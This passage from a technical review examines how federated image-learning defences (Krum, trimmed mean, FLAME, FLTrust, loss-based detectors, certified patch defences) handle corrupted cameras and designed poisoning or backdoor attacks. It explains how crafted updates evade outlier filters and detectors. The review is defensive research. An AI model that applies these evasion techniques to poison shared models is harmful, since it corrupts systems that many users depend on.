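2. It divides the losses into a low and a high cluster, starting from the lowest and the highest value.
3. It averages the models in the low cluster.

Operators often have no such images. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, propose SafeFL, in which the server makes its own:

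1. For the first 25 rounds (30 for some datasets), the server clusters the clients' models, averages the largest cluster and stores each resulting shared model.
2. It creates 100 artificial labelled images and adjusts them until training on them turns one stored model into something close to the model from 15 rounds later.
3. In every later round, it calculates the loss of each client's model on the artificial images.
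4. One version excludes clients whose loss is above the median. The other clusters the losses and averages the models in the largest cluster.

A loss test would detect a client with missing blocks only if that client sent a model that works less well. In the two-pixel example, a precise enough loss test would treat the client with noise and the client with independently missing pixels about the same, and would keep the harmless client that loses both pixels together.

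### Loss over time

Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, need no images on the server, because each client reports its own training loss:

1. The server calculates how much each client's loss has changed since the previous round, as a proportion of its previous value.
2. It flags a client if the change is very large, or if it is very small while the loss is still high.
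3. It reduces a flagged client's weight for a fixed number of rounds, then restores it if nothing else unusual happens.

If a camera breaks during training and the client's loss jumps from 0.5 to 0.8, the 60% rise may be enough to flag the client. The loss then settles at its new level, so the penalty can expire while the images are still damaged. A camera that was faulty from the start causes no jump. The check for small changes might catch it once the client's loss levels off, but it could equally flag an honest client with difficult images.

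### What the tests covered

The table lists the attacks in each study's main tests and some of the results. The F1 score in the first row combines the share of flagged clients that were malicious with the share of malicious clients that the detector flagged. A perfect score is 1.

| Source | Attacks | Damaged images with correct labels? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* | Gaussian noise added to updates, reversed updates, backdoors | No | F1 of 1.00 for noise, 0.97 to 1.00 for reversed updates, 0.87 to 1.00 for backdoors |
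| Hallaji and colleagues | Altered images, wrong labels, backdoors | Yes, type not stated | Ranked first of the methods compared on every type of attack |
| Sameera and colleagues | One class relabelled as another | No | 92% of the attacked class recognised, against 81% to 89% for rivals (Fashion-MNIST, 25% malicious) |
| Dou and colleagues | Crafted updates, backdoors | No | 95% to 100% of clients classified correctly (clustering version, CIFAR-10) |
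| Kritharakis and colleagues | Wrong labels, reversed updates, Gaussian noise added to updates | No | 64.9% accuracy under noise, against 12.2% for plain averaging (CIFAR-10) |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | One client of five misreports its loss | No | 84% accuracy, against 41% for plain averaging (MNIST) |

Two of these results are hard to reconcile with the methods as described. Plain averaging does not use reported losses, so a client that only misreports its loss cannot lower accuracy to 41%. Either the malicious client in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment also did something else, or the drop had another cause. The median version of SafeFL excludes half the clients by design. With 30% of clients malicious, it could classify at most 80% of them correctly, but Dou and colleagues report 90% for one attack on CIFAR-10. With no malicious clients, the maximum would be about 50%, but they report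 94%.

FedNIA's lead over other methods was smaller on the altered images that Hallaji and colleagues tested than on wrong labels. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* covers five deliberate attacks as well as label noise, but its only image corruption is Gaussian.

Scott, Luo and Ho (2026) give the most direct evidence on loss as a signal in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*. They trained ten clients with plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. In separate runs, they added Gaussian noise or assigned wrong labels to 20% to 60% of the images on two to eight clients. They then measured how often a randomly chosen corrupted image had a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one from the same client, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. With wrong labels, this happened 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 95% on house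 numbers, compared with only 64% on both datasets with noise.

A measure of the model's uncertainty, which ignores the label, did slightly better on noise (67% and 66%), but it did no better than guessing when the labels were wrong. Loss therefore separates even noisy images poorly from clean ones, and Scott and colleagues did not test missing blocks.

Averaging over many images makes a weak signal clearer. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 64% corresponds to a shift of half a standard deviation per image. Averaging over 1,000 images reduces the random error to only about 0.03 standard deviations, so a client whose images were all noisy would stand out if the honest clients were identical. Real honest clients differ, however, and Scott and colleagues found that the ranking of clients changed substantially with how unevenly the classes were spread.

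Results were more encouraging in *Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation* (2025), which used dental X-rays. Clients with added image noise or labelling errors consistently had higher training losses and learned more slowly than the others. But federated models trained with these clients still outperformed models that clients had trained alone, so noise or labelling errors were not necessarily a reason to exclude a client.

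The closest test for black patches is still the FedNS study, although its patches replace whole images. Li and colleagues have each client report the length of its gradient on each batch in the first round. The server then splits the clients into two clusters and treats the one with the higher scores as clean. On Fashion-MNIST, the two groups separated clearly when every image on five of the 20 clients was corrupted.

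The lower scores of damaged clients fit the two-pixel example, where blank images added nothing to the gradient and made it shorter. A detector that flags only unusually large updates would miss such clients. However, an image with a quarter missing should produce a smaller difference than a fully black one, and a check in the first round cannot detect a camera that breaks later.

### What a false alarm costs

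Suppose 10 of 100 clients are corrupted, and a detector catches 80% of the corrupted clients and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. It excludes 8 corrupted clients and 9 honest ones, so just over half of the excluded clients are honest. The corrupted share of the remaining clients falls from 10% to 2.4%, but a tenth of the honest data is lost. If the corruption was harmless, all 17 exclusions are a loss. If only two clients are corrupted, the same detector excludes one or two of them and about ten honest clients.

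The harm from false alarms also depends on whether they fall on the same clients every time. If they are random, each honest client misses one round in ten. But a clinic with an unusual scanner sends an unusual update in every round, so a detector may exclude it permanently. If 12 of the 100 clients are clinics that treat a rare disease, and the nine false alarms are all among them, the model loses three quarters of its examples of that disease. Overall accuracy may barely fall, because if the disease makes up 1% of the test images, failing on every one of them lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point.

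Loss-based detectors are particularly prone to this error. *FedRG* (2026) points out that networks eventually memorise mislabelled images, which lowers the loss on them, while difficult images with correct labels often keep a high loss. Pictures with missing blocks may be among these difficult images. A filter that keeps the images with the lowest loss can therefore keep mislabelled images and discard correctly labelled ones.

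*FedPCA* (2025) tries to protect clients with rare data by measuring a dispersion score as well as loss. It fits three Gaussian groups to these two measurements. Clients with common data have low loss and high dispersion, those with rare data have high loss and low dispersion, and mislabelled clients have a higher loss than expected from their dispersion. The method was built for wrong labels. A client with missing blocks could plausibly be placed in either high-loss group, so the server might keep it as a rare-data client or treat it as mislabelled.

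Dou and colleagues measured false alarms by running several detectors with no malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, a clustering defence called FLAME wrongly excluded 43% of the clients, and its final model reached 72% accuracy. The clustering version of SafeFL excluded no clients and reached 84%. False alarms probably do not explain the whole gap in accuracy, because another detector, DeepSight, also excluded no clients but reached only 75%.

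FLAME made fewer false alarms when 30% of the clients were malicious. The error rates that Dou and colleagues report match their overall accuracy only if the two column labels are swapped. With the labels swapped, FLAME wrongly excluded 28% of honest clients and missed 9% of malicious ones in one CIFAR-10 test. Out of every 100 clients, it therefore excluded about 27 malicious and 20 honest ones.

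### Does trusted data solve the problem?

Supporters of a loss test on trusted data can reasonably reply to most of these objections that the test measures whether a client's model is useful, so the server need not know in advance what the corruption looks like. A block should raise the loss when it harms the model and not otherwise, whatever its shape or colour.

Kritharakis and colleagues tested their method with five of ten clients mislabelling their images. It kept 88.7% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, while Multi-Krum fell to 43.1%. The mislabelling clients' updates resembled one another, which undermined Multi-Krum's distance-based rule but not their loss-based one.

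They also sketch a proof. Suppose the loss on the trusted images differs from the true average loss by at most δ, for every possible model. If the server keeps only the client model with the lowest loss on the trusted images, then

true loss of the chosen model ≤ average true loss of the honest clients' models + 2δ

The corrupted clients do not appear on the right-hand side at all, so the result holds for noise, missing blocks and deliberate attacks alike.

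Everything then depends on δ. Adding trusted images reduces its random part, but not the part caused by biased selection. Suppose the trusted set lacks one of ten equally common classes, and a model has a loss of 0.3 on the other nine but gives the correct label only a 1% probability on the missing one, which is a loss of 4.6. The model's true average loss is 0.73, but the server measures 0.3 however many images of the nine classes it collects. The server would therefore rank this model above one with a loss of 0.35 on all ten classes.

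Experiments with a related defence show the same weakness. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server trains on a small trusted set and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own. A hundred trusted images were enough to withstand the attacks on MNIST. The defence also tolerated some bias in the trusted set. The error rate under attack was 5% when 10% of the trusted images came from a single class, and at most 8% when that share was up to 40%. *XFED* (2026) tested stronger bias on the Purchase dataset, with 20% of clients malicious. As the share from one class rose from 10% to 90%, the measured impact of the attack nearly doubled, from 8.8 to 17.1.

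A client's model can improve the average even if it performs poorly on its own. After several passes over pictures of only cats and dogs, a client's model may do badly on a trusted set with ten classes, although its update helps the shared model recognise cats and dogs. A client with all ten classes and a quarter of every image missing could easily score better. A loss test would then exclude the cat-and-dog client first, even though its images are intact. Kritharakis and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every client a similar mix of classes, and they leave uneven data to future work. Their server also held about 5,000 trusted images for CIFAR-10, as many as each client had.

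SafeFL's artificial images remove the need to collect trusted data, and its clustering version classified at least 94% of clients correctly even on FEMNIST, where each client's handwriting differs. But the attacks it was tested on were designed to damage the model or plant a backdoor, which should make bad clients easier to separate than clients with a mild image fault. The artificial images also come from the federation's early rounds. If many cameras had the same fault from the beginning, the largest cluster could include them, and the artificial images would reflect a model that had already learned from the faulty data.

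Small trusted sets cannot measure small amounts of harm either. If a model is right about 67% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points on 100 images and 0.7 points on 5,000. Testing every client on the same images makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise, but 100 images would still rarely reveal a loss of one or two points. Trusted images must also resemble those from the cameras the model will be used with. If those cameras also have dead patches, a test on clean images will miss the benefit of a client whose damaged pictures taught the model to cope with them.

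## Does training against Gaussian noise protect a model from other image damage?

Engineers can also prepare the model for damaged images by adding Gaussian noise to its training pictures. A model trained this way usually copes better with noise and with some other fine-grained damage, such as scattered wrong pixels, but it can become worse at recognising images with fog or low contrast. In the published test closest to a missing block, one form of noise training helped very little and another raised the error rate.

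Noise training is meant to help the finished model classify new images, whereas robust aggregation and detectors filter clients. Experiments on noise training can show whether a network that tolerates noise also tolerates missing blocks. If it doesn't, noise is a poor stand-in for blocks in tests of this kind. These experiments cannot show whether a server would detect a client whose images have missing blocks, because they measure a model's predictions and a detector examines updates.

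The two defences can conflict. If a server excludes every client with noisy images, its model is trained only on clean ones and may do badly on noisy images at test time.

### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) trained nine networks, one on ordinary colour photographs and each of the others on a single type of distortion. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large public collection, and fell into 16 everyday classes, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. One of the distortions, uniform noise, adds an independent random number to every pixel, as Gaussian noise does, but the numbers come from a flat distribution. Another, salt-and-pepper noise, is much the same as impulse noise, the scattered black and white pixels of the kidney-stone tests.

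The specialised networks beat human observers on the distortions they had trained on. But the network trained on uniform noise scored close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa. Adding more distortions to the training did not help. A network trained on eight types of image scored only 11% to 14% on the type of noise left out of its training, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

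The noise in these experiments was heavy, and Geirhos and colleagues also removed the colour and 70% of the contrast before adding uniform noise. Milder noise gave a different result. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Lopes and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation varied between 0 and 0.1, on the scale from 0 to 1. They tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the corruptions of the Hendrycks benchmark to the CIFAR-10 test images at five severities. The table shows some of the accuracies.

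| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3% | 93.7% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% |
| Average of all corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% |

The gain on impulse noise shows that training on mild Gaussian noise protected the network against scattered substituted pixels. The losses on fog and low contrast were about as large as the gains on fine-grained damage.

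### Low and high frequencies

Yin and colleagues explain this pattern by treating an image as a sum of waves of brightness. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves describe fine texture and sharp edges. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Independent pixel noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it obscures the weak high ones first. A network trained on noise learns to rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. This helps against fine-grained damage, but fog and low contrast mainly alter the low frequencies that the network now relies on.

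A large missing block also mainly alters low frequencies. Each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 frequencies, and the nine lowest include the average brightness. By a short calculation, when a 16 by 16 block turns black, on average at least 66% of the total squared change falls in these nine, compared with 0.9% for Gaussian noise. The block's sharp edges put part of the remaining change into high frequencies.

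Yin and colleagues tested networks on images with noise added only to the same nine frequencies. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the one trained on Gaussian noise. This suggests that noise training would not help a network handle a black block and might make it perform worse.

However, frequencies don't explain everything. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because photographs carry so much of their information in the low ones. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that such noise destroys the natural statistics of the images. The strength of each frequency also doesn't show where the damage is. Noise with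 the same frequencies as a block would cover the whole picture, whereas the block leaves three quarters of it intact.

### Better-tuned noise and hidden regions

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) provide the strongest evidence for noise training in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They further trained a network already trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. After trying several strengths, they settled on a standard deviation of 0.5, half the range from black to white. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the same benchmark, rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. With the noise corruptions excluded, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, so the benefit extended to blur, weather and digital damage on average.

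Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used much heavier noise. Another earlier study, which found only a weak benefit, had added noise to every image and trained a different network from scratch. Keeping half the images clean seems to matter. Accuracy on undamaged images barely changed, from 76.1% before noise training to 75.9% after. Similarly, strong noise on half the clients did no harm in one of the federated tests on CIFAR-10.

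ImageNet-C has no corruption that removes a region of the image. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C. One of them, "checkerboard", hides parts of the picture. The table compares error rates, so lower is better.

| Training method | Average error, ImageNet-C | Error, checkerboard |
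|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 49.4% |
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 49.3% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 56.9% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 43.8% |

Rusak and colleagues extended their Gaussian training into adversarial noise training, in which a second network learns to produce the noise that most raises the classifier's error. This method had the lowest error of the four on the standard benchmark but the highest on hidden regions. AutoAugment, which applies a mixture of transformations, helped least on the benchmark and most on the checkerboard. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it helped on the checkerboard because its geometric transformations leave empty areas in the training images.

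This evidence has gaps. Mintun and colleagues did not test plain Gaussian training with a standard deviation of 0.5, and they used a ready-made adversarial-noise model whose training settings differed from those of the other models. On CIFAR-10, noise in patches reduced the checkerboard error slightly, from 23.3% to 21.6%. Still, a large gain on a standard benchmark does not guarantee any gain on images with hidden regions.

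A model may need only a few training images with a given kind of damage to cope with it. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of images with that noise was almost zero. If the same is true of missing blocks, images from a few faulty cameras in a federation could be enough for the shared model to cope with missing blocks, and a detector that excluded those cameras would remove the benefit.

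### What a certificate covers

Some defences offer a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer for a given image. The best-known method based on Gaussian noise is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, first train a network on noisy images. To classify a picture, they run many noisy copies of it through the network and return the most common answer. If the network gives this answer with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, the result provably stays the same for any change to the picture shorter than

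R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. The length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is 0.64.

This limit is far too small for a missing block. On a scale from 0 to 1, blacking out a 16 by 16 block of a CIFAR-10 image is a change of length 15.5, assuming average brightness and contrast. With 100,000 noisy copies, the method can certify a length of at most about 4σ, so covering the block would take noise with a standard deviation of nearly 4. That is about four times the range from black to white, and it would leave hardly anything of the picture visible. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified a length of 3 for only 12% of test images. By the same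 calculation, a length of 3 covers a black square of about 3 by 3 pixels.

The formula uses only the total size of the change, so confining the damage to one place does not strengthen the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the guarantee cannot be extended beyond R, because for any larger change, some network with the same probabilities would give a different answer. The model may well classify a picture with a missing block correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

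Certificates designed for patches assume that the damage is confined to a limited area but allow any pixel values inside it, so they cover both missing blocks and substituted ones. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) uses a network to classify many partial views of an image and counts each result as a vote. Suppose the views are 32 overlapping vertical strips, each four pixels wide. A patch five pixels wide touches eight of them. At worst, it moves eight votes from the leading class to the runner-up, so it cannot change the prediction if the lead is more than 16 votes, whatever the patch contains.

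On CIFAR-10, the method certified correct answers for 57.6% of test images against patches of 5 by 5 pixels. But a 16 by 16 block would touch 19 of the 32 strips, so certification would require a lead of more than 38 votes, which is impossible with only 32 strips voting. Patch size is a common weakness of these defences. According to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), an earlier defence called PatchGuard loses its guarantee if the patch is even slightly larger than expected. The more recent *CertMask* (2025) leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

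How well a certified patch defence works also depends on how the network was trained. PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with masks in two rounds, and its guarantee applies to any patch that fits inside one mask. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena and Verma, 2026) reports that PatchCleanser certified less than 5% of traffic-sign images with normally trained networks, because a single mask can hide the small symbol that tells one sign from another. Training a network on images with masked regions raised the figure from 4.8% to 60.0%.

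### Federated models and common corruptions

Federated studies have begun to measure test-time robustness too. Bekdache and Shanbhag (2025), in *DART*, simulated 100 clients that trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, and moved the extra training for robustness to the server. Every 200 rounds, the server takes the shared model and trains it on public, unlabelled images:

1. It makes two altered copies of each image by mixing transformations such as rotation, shifting and changes to the colour levels.
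2. It penalises the model for giving different predictions for the original and the copies.
3. It also penalises the model for departing from the predictions it made before this extra training.

The method trains on varied alterations rather than Gaussian noise, so its results help show whether such training also protects against other image damage. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C when classes were spread almost evenly among the clients.

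| Test images | Plain averaging | With DART |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 47.8% | 64.0% |
| Impulse noise | 55.6% | 69.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Low contrast | 68.2% | 73.8% |
| Spatter | 79.6% | 82.8% |
| Fog | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Changed brightness | 88.9% | 87.4% |
| Average of 19 corruptions | 70.5% | 77.4% |

The largest gains were on noise and blur, where plain averaging had made the most errors. Spatter, which adds stains, is the closest of these corruptions to a missing block. DART removed about 16% of the errors on spatter, compared with 31% on Gaussian noise. Bekdache and Shanbhag also used the CIFAR-10 version of Mintun and colleagues' benchmark, which includes the checkerboard. The average on that benchmark rose from 69.0% to 72.8%, but they do not report the checkerboard separately.

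When classes were very unevenly distributed, DART lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 37.1% to 32.9%, although the spread between runs was more than ten points. Training for robustness on the clients' own devices worked better when classes were evenly distributed. One such method reached 82.5% accuracy but took 2.6 times as long on each device.

DART would probably not repair the harm done by corrupted clients, because its second penalty keeps the model close to the average that the server has just computed, including any errors those clients introduced.

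## What changes when the corruption is designed and not random?

An attacker can look for the corruption that does the most harm without standing out, whereas a dead patch on a camera sensor is accidental. Attacks designed this way get past most outlier filters, so a defence that stops Gaussian noise can still fail against structured updates. The success of these attacks is weaker evidence about how defences handle random missing blocks, which lack most of the features that make them work.

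### Hiding among honest updates

Early work on robust aggregation mostly assumed that an attacker had to change the parameters a lot to do damage. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that small changes suffice. Their attackers use the data on the machines they control to estimate the mean and spread of honest updates. They then all send the same vector, which is no further from the mean than many honest updates are, and they push in the same direction every round.

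Checking the distances between updates does not expose such a vector. In the earlier example, two honest updates lie at a squared distance of about 2s²d, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each of d parameters. The attackers' vector has almost no noise, so its squared distance from an honest update is only about s²d. They can add a deliberate shift with a squared length of about s²d before their vector is farther from an honest update than honest updates are from each other. With a million parameters, that shift can be 1,000s long. A client with damaged images still has its own noise, so by the earlier calculation its update can shift by only about 50s without being detected.

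Sending identical copies also lowers the attackers' Krum scores. If ten of 51 clients send this vector, Krum scores each client on its 39 nearest neighbours, so an honest client scores 39 × 2s²d = 78s²d. Nine of an attacker's 39 neighbours are copies at distance zero, so it scores only 30 × 2s²d = 60s²d. Krum therefore picks the attackers' vector, and the model receives the whole shift.

The median also does worse than it would with a random fault. It moves by 0.18s when a fifth of clients shift by s but keep their own noise. If those clients all send exactly the same shifted value, it moves by 0.32s, more than the average's 0.20s.

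Baruch and colleagues' model reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no attack and no defence. With a fifth of the workers corrupted and a shift of one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 28% of its value under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum, which left Krum at about 20% accuracy.

*XFED* includes a later rerun of this attack on CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, and the rules ranked differently. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean each lost 39 percentage points, Multi-Krum lost 22 and the median lost 19. The attack did serious damage in both studies, but robust rules did worse than plain averaging only in the older one.

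### What later defences changed

Newer defences combine several checks or use information from more than one round. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews four of them. FLAME, the clustering defence with many false alarms, shortens long updates and then groups clients by the direction of their updates. Centred clipping gained a step called bucketing, which averages updates within random groups of clients before clipping so that unusual honest clients stand out less.

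*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* proposed that clients send a running average of their gradients, known as momentum. This makes a constant shift harder to hide, because averaging shrinks independent noise but not the shift. If the running average keeps 90% of its old value each round, the noise falls to about 23% of its original size. In the million-parameter example, the shift that a client with damaged images could hide would fall from about 50s to about 12s. The benefit is smaller with heterogeneous data, because lasting differences between honest clients don't shrink either.

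FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients whose updates are consistently far from the prediction. This could expose an attacker who changes tactics. But a client whose camera has a permanent dead patch trains on the same kind of damage every round, so its updates may be as predictable as those of a client with clean images.

Yang and colleagues designed attacks against all four defences and report that the attacks broke them. For FLDetector, a general method that kept malicious updates close to honest ones was enough, so they did not need an attack tailored to the defence.

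### Pixel patterns tied to a label

Baruch and colleagues also used small shifts to plant a backdoor. The attackers whitened a 5 by 5 pixel square in the corner of some training images and gave all those images the same label. The square covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, about a tenth as much as a 16 by 16 block.

An ordinary accuracy test does not detect this, because its images do not contain the square. On MNIST's handwritten digits, with 24% of workers corrupted, accuracy on normal images fell only from 96.1% to about 95% under Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean, yet the model gave the attackers' label to almost every image with the square. On CIFAR-10, the square produced that label on 81% to 95% of images under these rules, but normal accuracy fell by four to eight points. An operator might notice a drop of that size if they had a clean run to compare it with.

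*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors in a common framework. Attackers controlled 10% of the clients and altered 20 of every 64 training images. The server picked clients at random, so the number of attackers varied between rounds. The table shows how often a fixed square made the model output the attackers' label, averaged over the last 30 of 300 rounds of attack.

| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST (handwritten characters) |
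|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58% | 65% |
| Norm clipping | 49% | 67% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 60% | 26% |
| Geometric median | 81% | 99% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 86% |
| Krum | 5% | 0.2% |

Krum stopped this attack but failed on CIFAR-10 when the attackers sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round. The square then worked 76% of the time under Krum and less than 1% of the time under the trimmed mean. Krum failed because the enlarged updates were close to each other, though far from the honest ones.

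A pattern optimised against the model fooled it on every CIFAR-10 test image under all six rules. This result overstates how badly the rules failed, because such patterns fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attackers had sent any bad updates.

Detectors did poorly too. On CIFAR-10, FLAME caught 12% of the malicious updates that carried the fixed square, and only 4% of the updates it flagged were malicious, a lower share than flagging clients at random would have given. A version of Multi-Krum that was given the number of malicious updates in each round caught 83% of them on CIFAR-10 but only 26% on FEMNIST. DeepSight caught 10% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on FEMNIST.

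### Changing few parameters, or acting alone

Two studies from 2026 remove features that might have revealed the attackers. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, confine an existing attack to a thin chain of connected units through the network. The rest of the update imitates an honest one, so the whole update's length and direction look normal. In their tests, malicious clients' Multi-Krum distance scores closely matched those of honest clients.

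In the main attack of *XFED*, the malicious clients do not communicate. Each one shifts its own honest update in the opposite direction and uses the shared models that the server sends out to estimate how far it can shift it.

The next table shows by how many percentage points each attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 20% of clients were malicious and classes were spread evenly across clients. The first column of results uses the min-max attack, which keeps malicious updates about as close to the honest ones as those are to one another. Before Guo and colleagues confined it to a few parameters, this attack reduced accuracy by at most seven points under any of these defences.

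| Defence | Min-max attack on few parameters | Attack without coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 27 | 77 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 25 | 26 |
| Trimmed mean | 19 | 51 |
| Multi-Krum | 40 | 22 |
| FLAME | 32 | 68 |
| FLTrust | 23 | 9 |
| DnC | 10 | not tested |

The columns are not directly comparable, because Guo and colleagues' models reached only 45% to 56% accuracy without an attack, while those in the other study reached 80% to 87%. A 40-point loss therefore reduced Multi-Krum's accuracy in their tests to the level of random guessing.

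DnC ("divide and conquer") performed best against the attack on few parameters. It finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes the clients whose updates lie farthest along it. It probably did well because a small, consistent shift is easiest to detect in that direction. FLTrust, which uses trusted images, performed best against the uncoordinated attack.

### From designed attacks to random blocks

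Missing blocks do not necessarily get past outlier filters just because they, too, have structure. The filters fail when the structure is in the update, but a random block puts it in the image. The image affects the update through training, which limits what a damaged image can do.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) explain this limit in *Back to the Drawing Board* with the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, whatever data the client holds. An attacker who controls the update can report a slope of 50, but changing the images cannot produce one. The attackers in Baruch and colleagues' study also gained much of their advantage by removing the noise from their updates and sending identical copies, which faulty cameras cannot do.

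The pull from damaged images also weakens as the model adapts to them, whereas an attacker can keep pushing however the model changes. In the two-pixel example, under plain averaging, noise on a fifth of the clients would lower the weights only from 0.50 to 0.49, and noise on every client would lower them only to 0.44.

Even deliberate attacks work less well when their patterns are inconsistent. Dao and colleagues tested an attack in which each attacker adds only a fragment of the pattern, with the same number of pixels in total. Under plain averaging, the attack's success rate fell from 58% to 38% on CIFAR-10 and from 65% to 0.2% on FEMNIST, because the server rarely picked clients with matching fragments together. Randomly placed blocks unrelated to the label should teach the model even less of a pattern.

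Two results, however, suggest that corruption can do harm without some features of a designed attack. Baruch and colleagues used a shift that raised every parameter rather than targeting a weakness in the model. When all workers applied a shift of half a standard deviation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 59.6% to 28.4%. A shift that is large and constant enough can therefore do harm even if its direction was not chosen for that purpose. The uncoordinated attack was also effective without clients sending identical updates, but each client still sent an update directly opposed to what it had learned, and there is no particular reason to expect a missing block to produce such an update.

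A fault is most likely to resemble a designed attack by creating an accidental backdoor. The attackers in *BackFed* altered about 3% of all training images. A single camera in a small federation could supply that many images, mostly of cars, with the same dead patch. But the attackers put their square on pictures of classes other than the target, so the model could reduce its error only by learning the square. The camera's pictures do show cars, so the model can learn from the cars and is less likely to rely on the patch, though the risk is greater if the patch hides the car.

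### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most of these attacks assume far too many malicious clients. Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of its clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to alter the training data of at most 0.1% of clients, or the updates of at most 0.01%. Earlier studies of attacks that lower overall accuracy assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious.

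At these lower shares, even plain averaging lost little accuracy on CIFAR-10, falling from 86.6% to 85.1% when attackers altered data and to 82.9% when they altered updates. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that norm clipping, which is simple and takes little compute, is enough for large federations. Also, if 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, about 95% of rounds include no attackers.

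The study covers only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so it does not show that norm clipping stops backdoors. It also uses the best accuracy reached in any round, which can hide a later collapse. *XFED* instead averages accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds.

Other work also supports testing against smaller attacks. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) also criticises high attacker shares, and adds that studies often let a fixed number of attackers take part in every round. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) tested spam and malware detection, not images. Poisoned data on up to 5% of clients had a negligible effect. When 40% of clients each had a quarter of their samples poisoned, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

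Critics reply that an attacker may not need to break into so many phones. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) adds 240 fake clients to 1,200 real ones, and in 29 of 45 cases the model performed close to random guessing or worse. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator blocks fake accounts, and argue that an operator who can't do this should fix that before using federated learning. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) proposes a middle case, in which an attacker takes over a few real clients and uses their data to generate more data. *BadSampler* (2024) instead presents an attack meant to work within the realistic limits.

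*XFED* rejects the conclusion about plain averaging, arguing that malware could infect many phones and the attacker would not need to coordinate them. On MNIST, its attack broke several defences with 5% of clients malicious. That is 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for altered updates, and the malware campaign is hypothetical. The two sides disagree mainly about what an attack would cost, which neither has measured.

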